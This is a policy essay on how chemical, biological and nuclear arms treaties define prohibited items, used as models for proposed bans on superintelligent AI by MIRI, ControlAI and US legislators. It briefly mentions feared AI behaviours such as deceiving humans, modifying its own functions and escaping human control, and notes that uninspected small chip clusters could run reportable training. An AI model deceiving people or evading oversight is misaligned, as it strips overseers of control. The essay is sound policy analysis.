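# Chemical, biological and nuclear treaty definitions as models for defining a ban on superintelligent AI

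## What a treaty definition has to do, and the current proposals to ban superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities, does not yet exist. A research institute, a campaign group and two members of the United States Congress have each drafted a legal text that would ban anyone from building it, and all of them want the ban to become international. Such a ban must define what it forbids, and arms control treaties are the obvious models. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 define forbidden weapons by the purpose for which someone holds a germ or a chemical. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 forbids most states from having nuclear explosive devices for any purpose, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of the uranium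 and plutonium that a state could use to make them.

### The drafting problem

The diplomats who negotiated those agreements knew what they were banning. Armies had used mustard gas, chemists knew the formula of sarin, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Whoever drafts a ban on ASI has no existing system to describe. The drafter also cannot wait for one, because supporters of a ban expect that the first finished system may already be beyond human control. The definition therefore has to cover earlier work, when even the developers do not know how far it will lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would require states to give up both ASI and any activity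 that materially advances towards it, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI".

A rule that stops early work will also stop a lot of work that nobody wants to ban. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who co-wrote the American bill, said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI's proposed treaty would let the executive council of the treaty's agency exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology by a two-thirds vote. The definition has to be wide enough that a laboratory can't carry on under another description until it is too late to intervene, but not so wide that ordinary software engineers become offenders and governments refuse to sign.

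The line is hard to draw because the same thing can have both peaceful and harmful uses, a problem known as dual use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and it killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Uranium fuels power stations and is used in bombs. The chips used to train a model that reads X-rays could later train a far more dangerous model.

With AI, peaceful and dangerous uses share more than equipment. A factory can send some of its chlorine to a waterworks and some to a plant that fills shells, but a single trained model serves every user who can reach it. A model that learns to find flaws in software so that its owner can repair them has also learned much of what an attacker needs. The campaign group ControlAI tried to provide for this in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written for the British Parliament. Clause 13 would require ministers to make rules about capabilities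 that are harmless in themselves but liable to improve dangerous ones, through shared techniques or underlying competencies.

### Four jobs for a definition

A treaty definition can determine what the treaty prohibits, what states and companies must declare, what inspectors may examine, and what anyone may sell or export.

Each job needs different wording. A prohibition has to last for decades and cover weapons not yet invented, so broad language suits it, and courts or conferences of states can argue over hard cases later. A plant manager filling in an annual declaration needs a list of names and weights. Inspectors need something they can count or sample, and customs officers need a description that lets them recognise the goods at the border.

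For this reason, treaties often use different definitions for different tasks. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons through a general rule about purpose, and its three schedules list chemicals subject to declaration, inspection and trade limits. A poison on none of these schedules is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to kill people with it. The NPT forbids nuclear explosive devices, while IAEA inspectors spend most of their effort on nuclear material, and groups of exporting countries keep separate lists of equipment that they will sell only under certain conditions.

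Arguments about AI go wrong when people confuse these jobs. A critic may dismiss a numerical threshold because it fails to capture what superintelligence is, although its drafter meant it only to decide who must file a report. Critics may also dismiss a broad prohibition because no inspector could apply it, although inspectors would use different criteria.

### The three texts

MIRI's text is a treaty, and the other two are national bills. Each bill would require its government to seek an international ban, so its definition could also be used in a treaty.

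The MIRI draft accompanies the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and has no official standing. The draft says its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. They offer the text as an illustration, call its numerical limits guesses that need further study, and expect governments would in practice spread its contents over several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons.

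ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the text on 7 September 2026, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member rather than the government. Ministers declined to support it. According to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they do not think a ban is the "right approach", though they are "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Private members' bills seldom become law without government backing. The definition of ASI in Out-Law's report on the bill's introduction, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches clause 3 of ControlAI's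 draft almost word for word. This is good evidence that Sobel introduced the text ControlAI had published, but it is not proof, because the other clauses may differ and the reporter may have worked from ControlAI's copy.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both were still in committee in early November, when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described the proposal. An earlier Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill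 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the shape of their AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress in January 2027. The current bills will lapse if they do not pass before then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

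Sanders and Casar have already changed their description of their bill once. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". Under the earlier wording, an AI that equalled people across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, would have been illegal.

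### Training compute

Both the MIRI draft and the American bill quantify AI development by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To train a model, a computer runs examples through a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. It measures the error in the output, changes the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Engineers call each such step a floating-point operation, abbreviated FLOP. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

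The House version of the American bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. MIRI's draft would set the limit ten times lower, banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It would also ban any run above 10²³ operations that continues the training of an existing model.

MIRI's draft also specifies how to count operations. It uses either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Computers can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and this rule prevents developers from counting an operation on such numbers as less than one operation.

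The MIRI draft also separates the four jobs fairly clearly. It prohibits ASI, which it defines by what such a system could do, and separately prohibits training above the ceiling. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the run to the treaty's agency before training begins and hand over the training code. The agency may then demand copies of the model at intermediate stages or order a pause, but if it does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. Runs below 10²² FLOP do not need approval.

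Inspection depends on a different quantity, the size of a chip cluster. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Only states that join the treaty may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI if left unsupervised.

Sixteen H100s, a group small enough to escape inspection, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at the full speed assumed in the draft. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in about a week. Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at full speed all the time. An owner could therefore use such a group for a run that ought to have been reported, though it would be poorly suited to a banned one. For runs of reportable size,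 the draft relies heavily on developers' honesty and on governments' supervision of their own territory.

ControlAI's bill uses compute differently. Ministers would designate the main suppliers of computing capacity, and each supplier would keep a register of its customers, how much capacity they receive and, as far as it knows, what they want it for. A supplier that suspects a customer of using the capacity for an offence would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The offence of developing ASI, in clause 7, has no numerical threshold.

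### Misuse and loss of control

People who want a ban fear both misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person, company or government uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as designing a biological weapon. Loss of control is when the system does things that its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop. Casar warned of both in the press release when he described superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Sobel's speech to Parliament was almost entirely about loss of control. Out-Law reported that he called superintelligent AI "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

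The American bill also restricts systems that show certain warning signs. One of these, the ability to give people substantial help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, mainly concerns misuse. Roll Call also lists the abilities to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, which matter mostly to people who expect humans to lose control of the system.

A law against misuse can depend on who has the system and what they intend to do with it, leaving honest users alone. Considering intent gives little protection against loss of control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a laboratory that builds one to cure cancer exposes everyone to the same danger as a laboratory that builds one for conquest. Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft therefore provides that if the accused deliberately set out to develop ASI, it is no defence that they intended to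 produce benefits.

The argument depends on its first premise. Someone who expects engineers to learn how to control such systems has less reason to ignore good intentions and would put more weight on who uses the system and for what purpose. Even MIRI's preamble limits its aim to preventing ASI "under present conditions".

The negotiators of the chemical treaty did not have to choose between these positions. A nerve agent has no plans of its own, so they could make its status as a weapon depend on its holders' purposes.

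## How the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits by purpose

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the ban, and Article II defines the things it covers. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* reproduces Article I, in which each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a state may not use gas even to retaliate against an enemy that used it first. The ban also applies in civil wars and other domestic conflicts, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not cover. Because the ban is absolute, the definition of chemical weapons has to exclude ordinary chemistry.

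### The three parts of the definition

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, which carries out the treaty from The Hague, publishes the text of Article II. Paragraph 1 gives "chemical weapons" three meanings, and an item needs to fit only one of them:

- toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them, unless the holder intends them for a purpose that the treaty permits and the types and quantities fit that purpose;
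- munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or other harm by releasing such chemicals;
- equipment "specifically designed" for use directly in connection with those munitions and devices.

Each part of the definition applies on its own, so a drum of sarin is a chemical weapon even without a shell, and so is an empty shell built to scatter sarin. A state can't escape the ban by storing the sarin and the shells separately.

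The clauses on munitions and equipment are fairly narrow. The U.S. government reads "directly" in the equipment clause as "solely", so a howitzer or an aircraft that could deliver gas is not itself a chemical weapon. A smoke shell is also legal, unless someone designed it to kill by releasing a toxic chemical.

The clause on chemicals is very broad. Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it is made, so it includes poisons from plants and bacteria. It also includes anaesthetics, because they cause temporary incapacitation. It excludes explosives, which kill by blast, and herbicides that harm only plants. A precursor is any reactant that takes part in making a toxic chemical, at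 any stage and by any method.

Taken alone, these definitions would count much of what the world's chemical industry produces as chemical weapons, but the exception for permitted purposes prevents that. The rule bans an item for every purpose except stated permitted ones, instead of naming banned items. Lawyers call this design the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the kind and amount held are consistent with that purpose.

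### The four permitted purposes

Paragraph 9 lists the "purposes not prohibited". The broadest group covers industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes". The list also includes purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons, such as testing an army's gas masks.

Armed forces may use toxic chemicals for military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare. The U.S. government gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. Some rocket fuels are very poisonous, but armies hold them to propel rockets. The last permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

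The list is closed, so a toxic chemical intended for any other purpose counts as a weapon. But "other peaceful purposes" can include uses that nobody had thought of in 1993. Article II does not define "peaceful" or "law enforcement", and states have argued hardest over "law enforcement".

### Intent, types and quantities

Paragraph 1 adds an objective types-and-quantities test to the intent element. The chemicals held, and their amounts, must fit the permitted purpose claimed for them. Under a rule based only on intent, a government could call its nerve agent a research chemical, and inspectors could not verify what it intended. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes the test as a protection against abuse of the intent element.

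The holder has to satisfy both conditions. Suppose a state has 500 tonnes of sarin and says it is for medical research. Medical research is a permitted purpose, but it could never use 500 tonnes, so the stock is a chemical weapon whatever the state says. A claim can also fail because of the type of chemical. In the U.S. government's example, police may not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, although capturing prisoners is law enforcement.

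Checking whether a chemical's type and quantity are consistent with a peaceful purpose can rule out that purpose but cannot confirm it. A defence laboratory may lawfully hold a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, but the same amount held by an assassin is a chemical weapon.

Paragraph 1 sets no quantity limit, because a reasonable amount depends on the use. Paragraph 8 does include a figure, in its definition of the factories that states must close and destroy or, exceptionally, convert. A plant built or used since 1946 counts as a chemical weapons production facility if its final stage yields a chemical that could be used as a weapon and the state has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year. The chemical does not have to be on any of the treaty's schedules. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. So are plants that produce the chemical as an unavoidable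 by-product, if it makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output and the plant is open to inspection.

### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

The purpose criterion is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces it to technical committees of the League of Nations, which worked on the problem for several years after the Geneva Protocol. It first appeared in full in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34. The Biological Weapons Convention also bases its prohibition on it.

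A list of banned chemicals would have failed in two ways. Listing chlorine would have stopped waterworks from using it to disinfect water, but leaving it off would have made chlorine shells legal. The list would also have covered only poisons that were already known, and chemists can often alter a molecule slightly while keeping it toxic. According to the U.S. government, the broad definition was meant to prohibit "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in types and quantities that no permitted purpose could justify. It covered the Novichok nerve agents, for instance, before they were added to the Convention's schedules of chemicals.

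Article II mentions the treaty's schedules only in brackets, as lists for verification. The U.S. government still expected most states to consult them when deciding which agents count as weapons. That is understandable, because looking up a name in a list is easier than judging someone's purposes, as the criterion requires. The drafters accepted the uncertainty of such judgements so that the ban would not go out of date.

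### One chemical in three places

Suppose a waterworks, a university laboratory and an army depot all hold chlorine. The waterworks treats 100 million litres of water a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, so it uses 200 kilograms of the chemical a day. The table applies Article II to invented stocks.

| Holder | Stock and container | Stated purpose | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
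| Waterworks | 20 tonnes in industrial drums | Disinfecting water | No: this is 100 days' supply |
| Waterworks | 2,000 tonnes in industrial drums | Disinfecting water | Probably: this is 27 years' supply |
| Laboratory | 5 kilograms in a small cylinder | Research on lung injuries | No |
| Laboratory | 20 tonnes in industrial drums | Research on lung injuries | Yes: no such research needs this much |
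| Army depot | 50 kilograms in cylinders | Testing gas-mask filters | No: this is a protective purpose |
| Army depot | 50 kilograms in mortar shells | Testing gas-mask filters | Yes: nobody needs shells to test a filter |

No single quantity threshold could replace the Convention's purpose test, because twenty tonnes of a toxic chemical may be permitted at a waterworks but count as a chemical weapon at a laboratory. Ownership by an army does not determine whether a chemical counts as a weapon either.

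The mortar shells are chemical weapons under the definition even when empty, because they were designed to release a poison. They are also strong evidence that the stated purpose for the chlorine is false. Industrial containers are much weaker evidence of purpose. In a report on Syria, the OPCW (2026) added a note to a table of cylinder markings saying that industrial gas cylinders "are intended for multiple uses".

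If the manager of the waterworks agrees to supply a militia with four drums for an attack, those drums immediately become chemical weapons because their intended purpose has changed. An inspector who visited the next morning could not detect this change from the stock, which would still be the same 20 tonnes in the same drums.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013. On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive to retake the city of Douma, two yellow cylinders hit residential buildings in the city. One burst on the roof of a three-storey block and filled it with chlorine, killing 43 people. The other broke through a roof into an empty flat and leaked slowly. The OPCW sent its Investigation and Identification Team to find out who was responsible. The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped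 both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). Syria refused to let the team visit the sites, so it relied on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, computer modelling and trials in which experts dropped cylinders.

The team reached similar conclusions about other attacks. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* reported the team's finding that a helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Saraqib in February 2018, affecting at least 12 people. In January 2026 the team attributed an October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita to the Syrian air force. The chlorine cylinder used there injured 35 named people, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service.

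Chlorine is on no schedule, but it still counted as a chemical weapon at Douma because dropping it on a block of flats serves none of the purposes that paragraph 9 permits. The dispute was about what had happened. The team tested theories that someone had staged the scene, and followed up scenarios suggested by Syria and other states, but found no concrete information to support them. Its mandate was to establish facts, and it left the OPCW's governing bodies to formally rule on whether Syria had broken the treaty.

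Under Article II, chlorine becomes a weapon as soon as someone produces or stores it for an attack, and Article I applies in peacetime as well as in war. Press reports often describe the law too narrowly. For example, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* said that chlorine is not an internationally banned toxin, but that using any chemical substance in armed conflict is banned.

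The Syrian cases also show a weakness in the types-and-quantities test. A country that disinfects its water with chlorine has good reason to hold many tonnes of it, and a few missing cylinders would be hard to notice in its accounts. The prohibition covered the Douma cylinders before the helicopter took off, but inspectors had little chance of recognising them as weapons until the chlorine had killed people.

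### Riot control agents

Paragraph 7 defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly produces "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" in humans that disappear soon after exposure ends. Tear gas is the usual example. Police may use it under the law enforcement exemption, but Article I forbids states to use it "as a method of warfare". One reason for the ban is that soldiers who see a cloud of gas coming towards them can't tell whether it is tear gas or a deadlier gas, and may retaliate with lethal chemical weapons.

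States have disagreed about whether tear gas is subject to the general purpose criterion or only to the rule about warfare. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that the criterion applies because every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical. The U.S. government's analysis describes riot control agents as "defined separately from chemical weapons", which is compatible with the view that the criterion does not apply to them.

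The choice affects what a state may stockpile. If the rule about warfare were the only limit, a state could fill artillery shells with tear gas and break the treaty only when it fired them in a war. If Chayes and colleagues are right, the shells are already chemical weapons, because police do not use artillery for crowd control. The text supports them, since paragraph 2 covers temporary incapacitation and makes no exception for riot control agents. Police use tear gas because it temporarily incapacitates people, so it falls under paragraph 2 even if it is only a mild irritant.

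The treaty gives outsiders little help in checking whether a state holds chemicals for a permitted purpose. Under Article III, each state must declare the name, structural formula and registry number of every chemical it holds for riot control, and update the declaration within 30 days of any change. It does not have to declare quantities, so other states can use the declaration to judge whether the types of chemical fit policing, but not whether the amounts do.

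### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 armed men took an audience hostage at the Dubrovka Theatre in Moscow. Russian special forces ended the siege by releasing an aerosol that acted on the central nervous system. The hostages were freed, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022). Quinn calls it the only large-scale use of such an aerosol to date.

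The agent was a toxic chemical, since its users intended it to incapacitate people. It was not a riot control agent. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the organisation's head, later found that chemicals of this kind do not meet the definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. The agent's use could therefore be lawful only as law enforcement.

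There is a reasonable case that the Convention permitted the use of a toxic chemical in the rescue. Freeing hostages is police work, and the gunmen might have killed everyone in the building. Paragraph 9 permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may use some of them for other tasks.

The case against depends on the types-and-quantities test. A doctor gives an anaesthetic to one patient and monitors their breathing, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a hall, people react to it differently, and it must work fast enough to stop a gunman from shooting. The Scientific Advisory Board concluded that these factors can leave a very low safety margin. A dose that reliably disables the gunmen is likely to kill some hostages, so critics can argue that the chemical is the wrong type for a rescue, just as nerve gas is the wrong type for catching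 prisoners.

A broad reading of law enforcement would also let a state develop the agents, devices and trained crews it would need in a war. States can differ widely in how they read the exemption. The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) notes that Germany and Switzerland declared in 2013 that their laws allowed only riot control agents for law enforcement.

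### The 2021 decision on aerosols

Nineteen years after the siege, the treaty's members voted on the question at their annual meeting, the Conference of the States Parties. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), adopted on 1 December, states that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and India, Pakistan and South Africa abstained. The supporters made up less than half of the organisation's 193 members.

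The OPCW (2021) emphasised that the decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement. Hospitals may still use the same chemicals, including the opioid fentanyl. The decision does not address a dart that injects an anaesthetic, or an aerosol that attacks another system of the body. Quinn reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the vote but wanted the ban to cover both. The members based their understanding on the current science, so they also asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep that science under review.

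Russia had set out its objections in March 2021, when 32 states were sponsoring an earlier draft. It complained that the draft named no chemicals and that almost any substance affecting the body acts on the central nervous system through the nerves. Without a list, it argued, any state could accuse any other of a breach, and sanctions might follow. Russia also feared the draft would harm medicine and industry, and it mentioned inhaled drugs. After the vote, its envoy told TASS that about 10,000 such substances were in use in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields.

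The worry about industry is weak, because the decision leaves peaceful uses alone. The complaint about the missing list would apply equally to Article II, which has never relied on one. Russia's point that no international agreement defines "law enforcement" is harder to answer. Russia concluded that each state may decide for itself what the term means. If so, any government could widen its own exemption, limited only by the types-and-quantities test.

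Russia also argued that the sponsors were creating a new obligation, which required a formal amendment. An amendment fails if a single state votes against it, as NACWC explains, so Russia could have blocked one. The sponsors replied in effect that they were only interpreting words already in the treaty, which required only a vote of the Conference. Their interpretation is a sensible application of the types-and-quantities test. Its legal weight is less certain because ten parties rejected it, and an interpretation binds the parties more clearly when all of them accept it.

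Russia and the United States both treated incapacitating agents as chemical weapons unless a permitted purpose applied. They argued about how far that purpose extended, and neither tried to narrow the definition of a chemical weapon. In a paper, Russia accused Western countries of researching incapacitating agents, which it said contradicted the convention because such agents are toxic chemicals under paragraph 2. The United States, quoted by Quinn, warned that states must not hide offensive programmes "under the guise" of law enforcement.

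### Writing the criterion into national law

The convention binds states, and a state cannot prosecute a company or a terrorist under a treaty alone unless its constitution allows this. Each member must therefore pass laws that extend the prohibitions to people and companies. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members.

A national law that punished only work with scheduled chemicals would be simple to enforce, but it would not cover someone who filled a bomb with chlorine. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) avoids this gap by copying the treaty's definition, including the exception for permitted purposes. Most of the Act came into force only in July 2005, eight years after the treaty did.

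Progress elsewhere has been slow enough that the Conference has kept a plan of action on national legislation. In 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect, it was still reviewing annual reports on the subject, including one on basic measures for all members and another on additional measures for states whose chemical industry must make declarations. The number of states that have passed laws is only a rough guide to how well they have adopted the criterion, because a law can regulate scheduled chemicals thoroughly and still omit the general prohibition.

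## How the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits by purpose without a list

The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same general purpose criterion as the chemical treaty but has no schedules or inspectors, so its history shows how well a purpose rule works almost on its own. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. It now has 189 member states.

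### The wording of Article I

Article I, which the National Academies Press reprints, obliges each state "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" either of the following:

- "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" on peaceful grounds, which the article describes as "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes";
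- "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that someone designed to use "such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as ricin from castor beans. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by vaccination, and protective work includes making masks and germ detectors. A vaccine company may grow anthrax bacteria to test its product, but it may not grow tonnes of them if a few kilograms are enough.

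The first clause of Article I covers types, quantities and justification but, unlike the chemical definition, does not mention the holder's intentions. It is better read as requiring each holder to have their own justification, because a very literal reading would miss a poisoner with one vial of anthrax that many laboratories could justify holding. The United States Congress adopted the better reading in a 2001 criminal law, which punishes anyone who possesses an agent that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify "under the circumstances".

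Article I has no exemption for law enforcement, so a government could not defend releasing a germ in a theatre as police work. It also does not mention research, so a state may study a dangerous germ but may not "develop" one without a peaceful justification. The treaty does not define where research ends and development begins.

The treaty sets no permitted quantity for any agent, partly because living agents multiply. Twenty doublings turn one gram of bacteria into about a tonne, so a state with suitable tanks could keep a tiny stock and grow the rest when it wanted a weapon. Owning such tanks is weak evidence of purpose, because many industries use them. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that controls on breweries were even considered in early efforts to restrict biological weapons.

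### How review conferences keep the ban current

Member states meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they have used these conferences to declare what Article I covers. In 1986 they agreed that it applies to all natural or artificially created agents, and to synthetic copies of natural toxins. In 1996 they named genetic engineering and the results of genome studies among the developments it covers. In 2006 they added agents altered by humans, and the components of agents.

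None of these declarations changed the treaty's text. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" already covered a toxin made in a laboratory, so the conferences only had to confirm this. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". The conference instead declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes would break the treaty, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

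The review conferences decide by consensus, so their interpretations carry more legal weight than the disputed 2021 decision on aerosols under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a single state can block a declaration, and the 2001–02 conference ended without one. The declarations establish that Article I covers genetically modified germs, but they leave open the hardest question, which is how much of such a germ a defence laboratory may keep.

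Article I can cover agents that no one has yet made. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 the chair of a working group on the treaty pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A list of known diseases would not have included these viruses. Article I already applies to them, and allows them if they serve a peaceful purpose such as killing harmful bacteria.

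### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which was nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production.

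In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues eventually mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Defectors, including Alibek, gave Western governments much fuller accounts of the programme from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

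*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a failure of the convention, which had no formal inspection process and relied too much on states' self-reporting. The case is strong evidence for inspection but weak evidence against the purpose rule, because no peaceful purpose could have justified the Soviet stocks, and the government hid them instead of defending them as lawful. A list would not have stopped the programme either, since any list would have included anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the Soviet Union would have broken that rule in secret too.

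The lack of inspectors mattered more because the programme could pass as vaccine production. Vaccine plants and weapons plants both need cultures of dangerous germs, large tanks and sealed rooms. Without access to production records and staff, foreign governments could not tell from the buildings which kind of plant they were seeing.

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, views the treaty's record more favourably. He accepts that the treaty lacks an institution and formal verification, but notes that biological weapons have spread less widely than many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The difficulty of using them may also have limited their spread. Lewis argues that they are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the attacker. Because the two causes are hard to separate, the small number of known programmes does not show how much the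 ban achieved.

### The American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the New York Times that the United States had secretly carried out or planned three projects to study biological threats.

In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, because it feared that such devices were for sale. Officials said the copy lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced a harmless relative of anthrax. In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, and to test whether the American vaccine worked against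 it.

All three projects had a plausible protective purpose, but experts disagreed about whether the treaty permitted them. Clear Vision divided government lawyers. The first clause of Article I allows agents for protective purposes, but the second, on weapons and equipment, has no such exception. Critics could therefore argue that a bomblet is designed to scatter germs in war, no matter who copies it or why. Defenders could reply that the clause covers only devices designed "for hostile purposes", and that the agency had designed its copy for a laboratory test.

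The critics' reading is more convincing for a complete weapon than for a single device that has no fuse and never held a live weapon agent. If a defensive motive were enough, a state could keep an arsenal and call every bomb a test model. But the treaty does not specify how many parts a copy must have before it counts as a weapon.

Project Jefferson raised a different problem. A small sample of the modified strain was a reasonable amount for testing a vaccine, so the project could pass the types-and-quantities test. But the experiment might show that the strain defeated the vaccine, which an attacker would want to know. Defensive and offensive researchers would run the same experiment and differ only in how they used the result.

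### Inferring purpose from the evidence

When defensive and weapons work look the same, outsiders have to infer the purpose from other evidence, and the most useful evidence is scale. A few grams of anthrax could be for vaccine testing, but hundreds of tonnes could not, so the types-and-quantities test can distinguish Project Jefferson from the Soviet production plants. The test is much less useful at the research stage, when weapons and defence programmes both need only small samples.

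Secrecy can also be evidence of a banned purpose, but some secrecy is lawful. The Soviet Union hid its programme because it was illegal. The United States had a lawful reason to keep some of its results secret, since a report on which germs defeat its vaccine would help an attacker. Critics still complained that it had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members had agreed in 1986 to exchange. A state can protect its results while disclosing that a project exists, who runs it and roughly how large it is. If it hides even those facts, other governments have more reason to suspect it.

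The surrounding activity can reveal more about purpose than the laboratory work. Soldiers who train to spray germs, or factories that fill bombs with them, are hard to explain as part of a vaccine programme. How observers interpret even this evidence depends on what they already believe. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme, although President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Anyone who believed this would see American defence research as confirmation.

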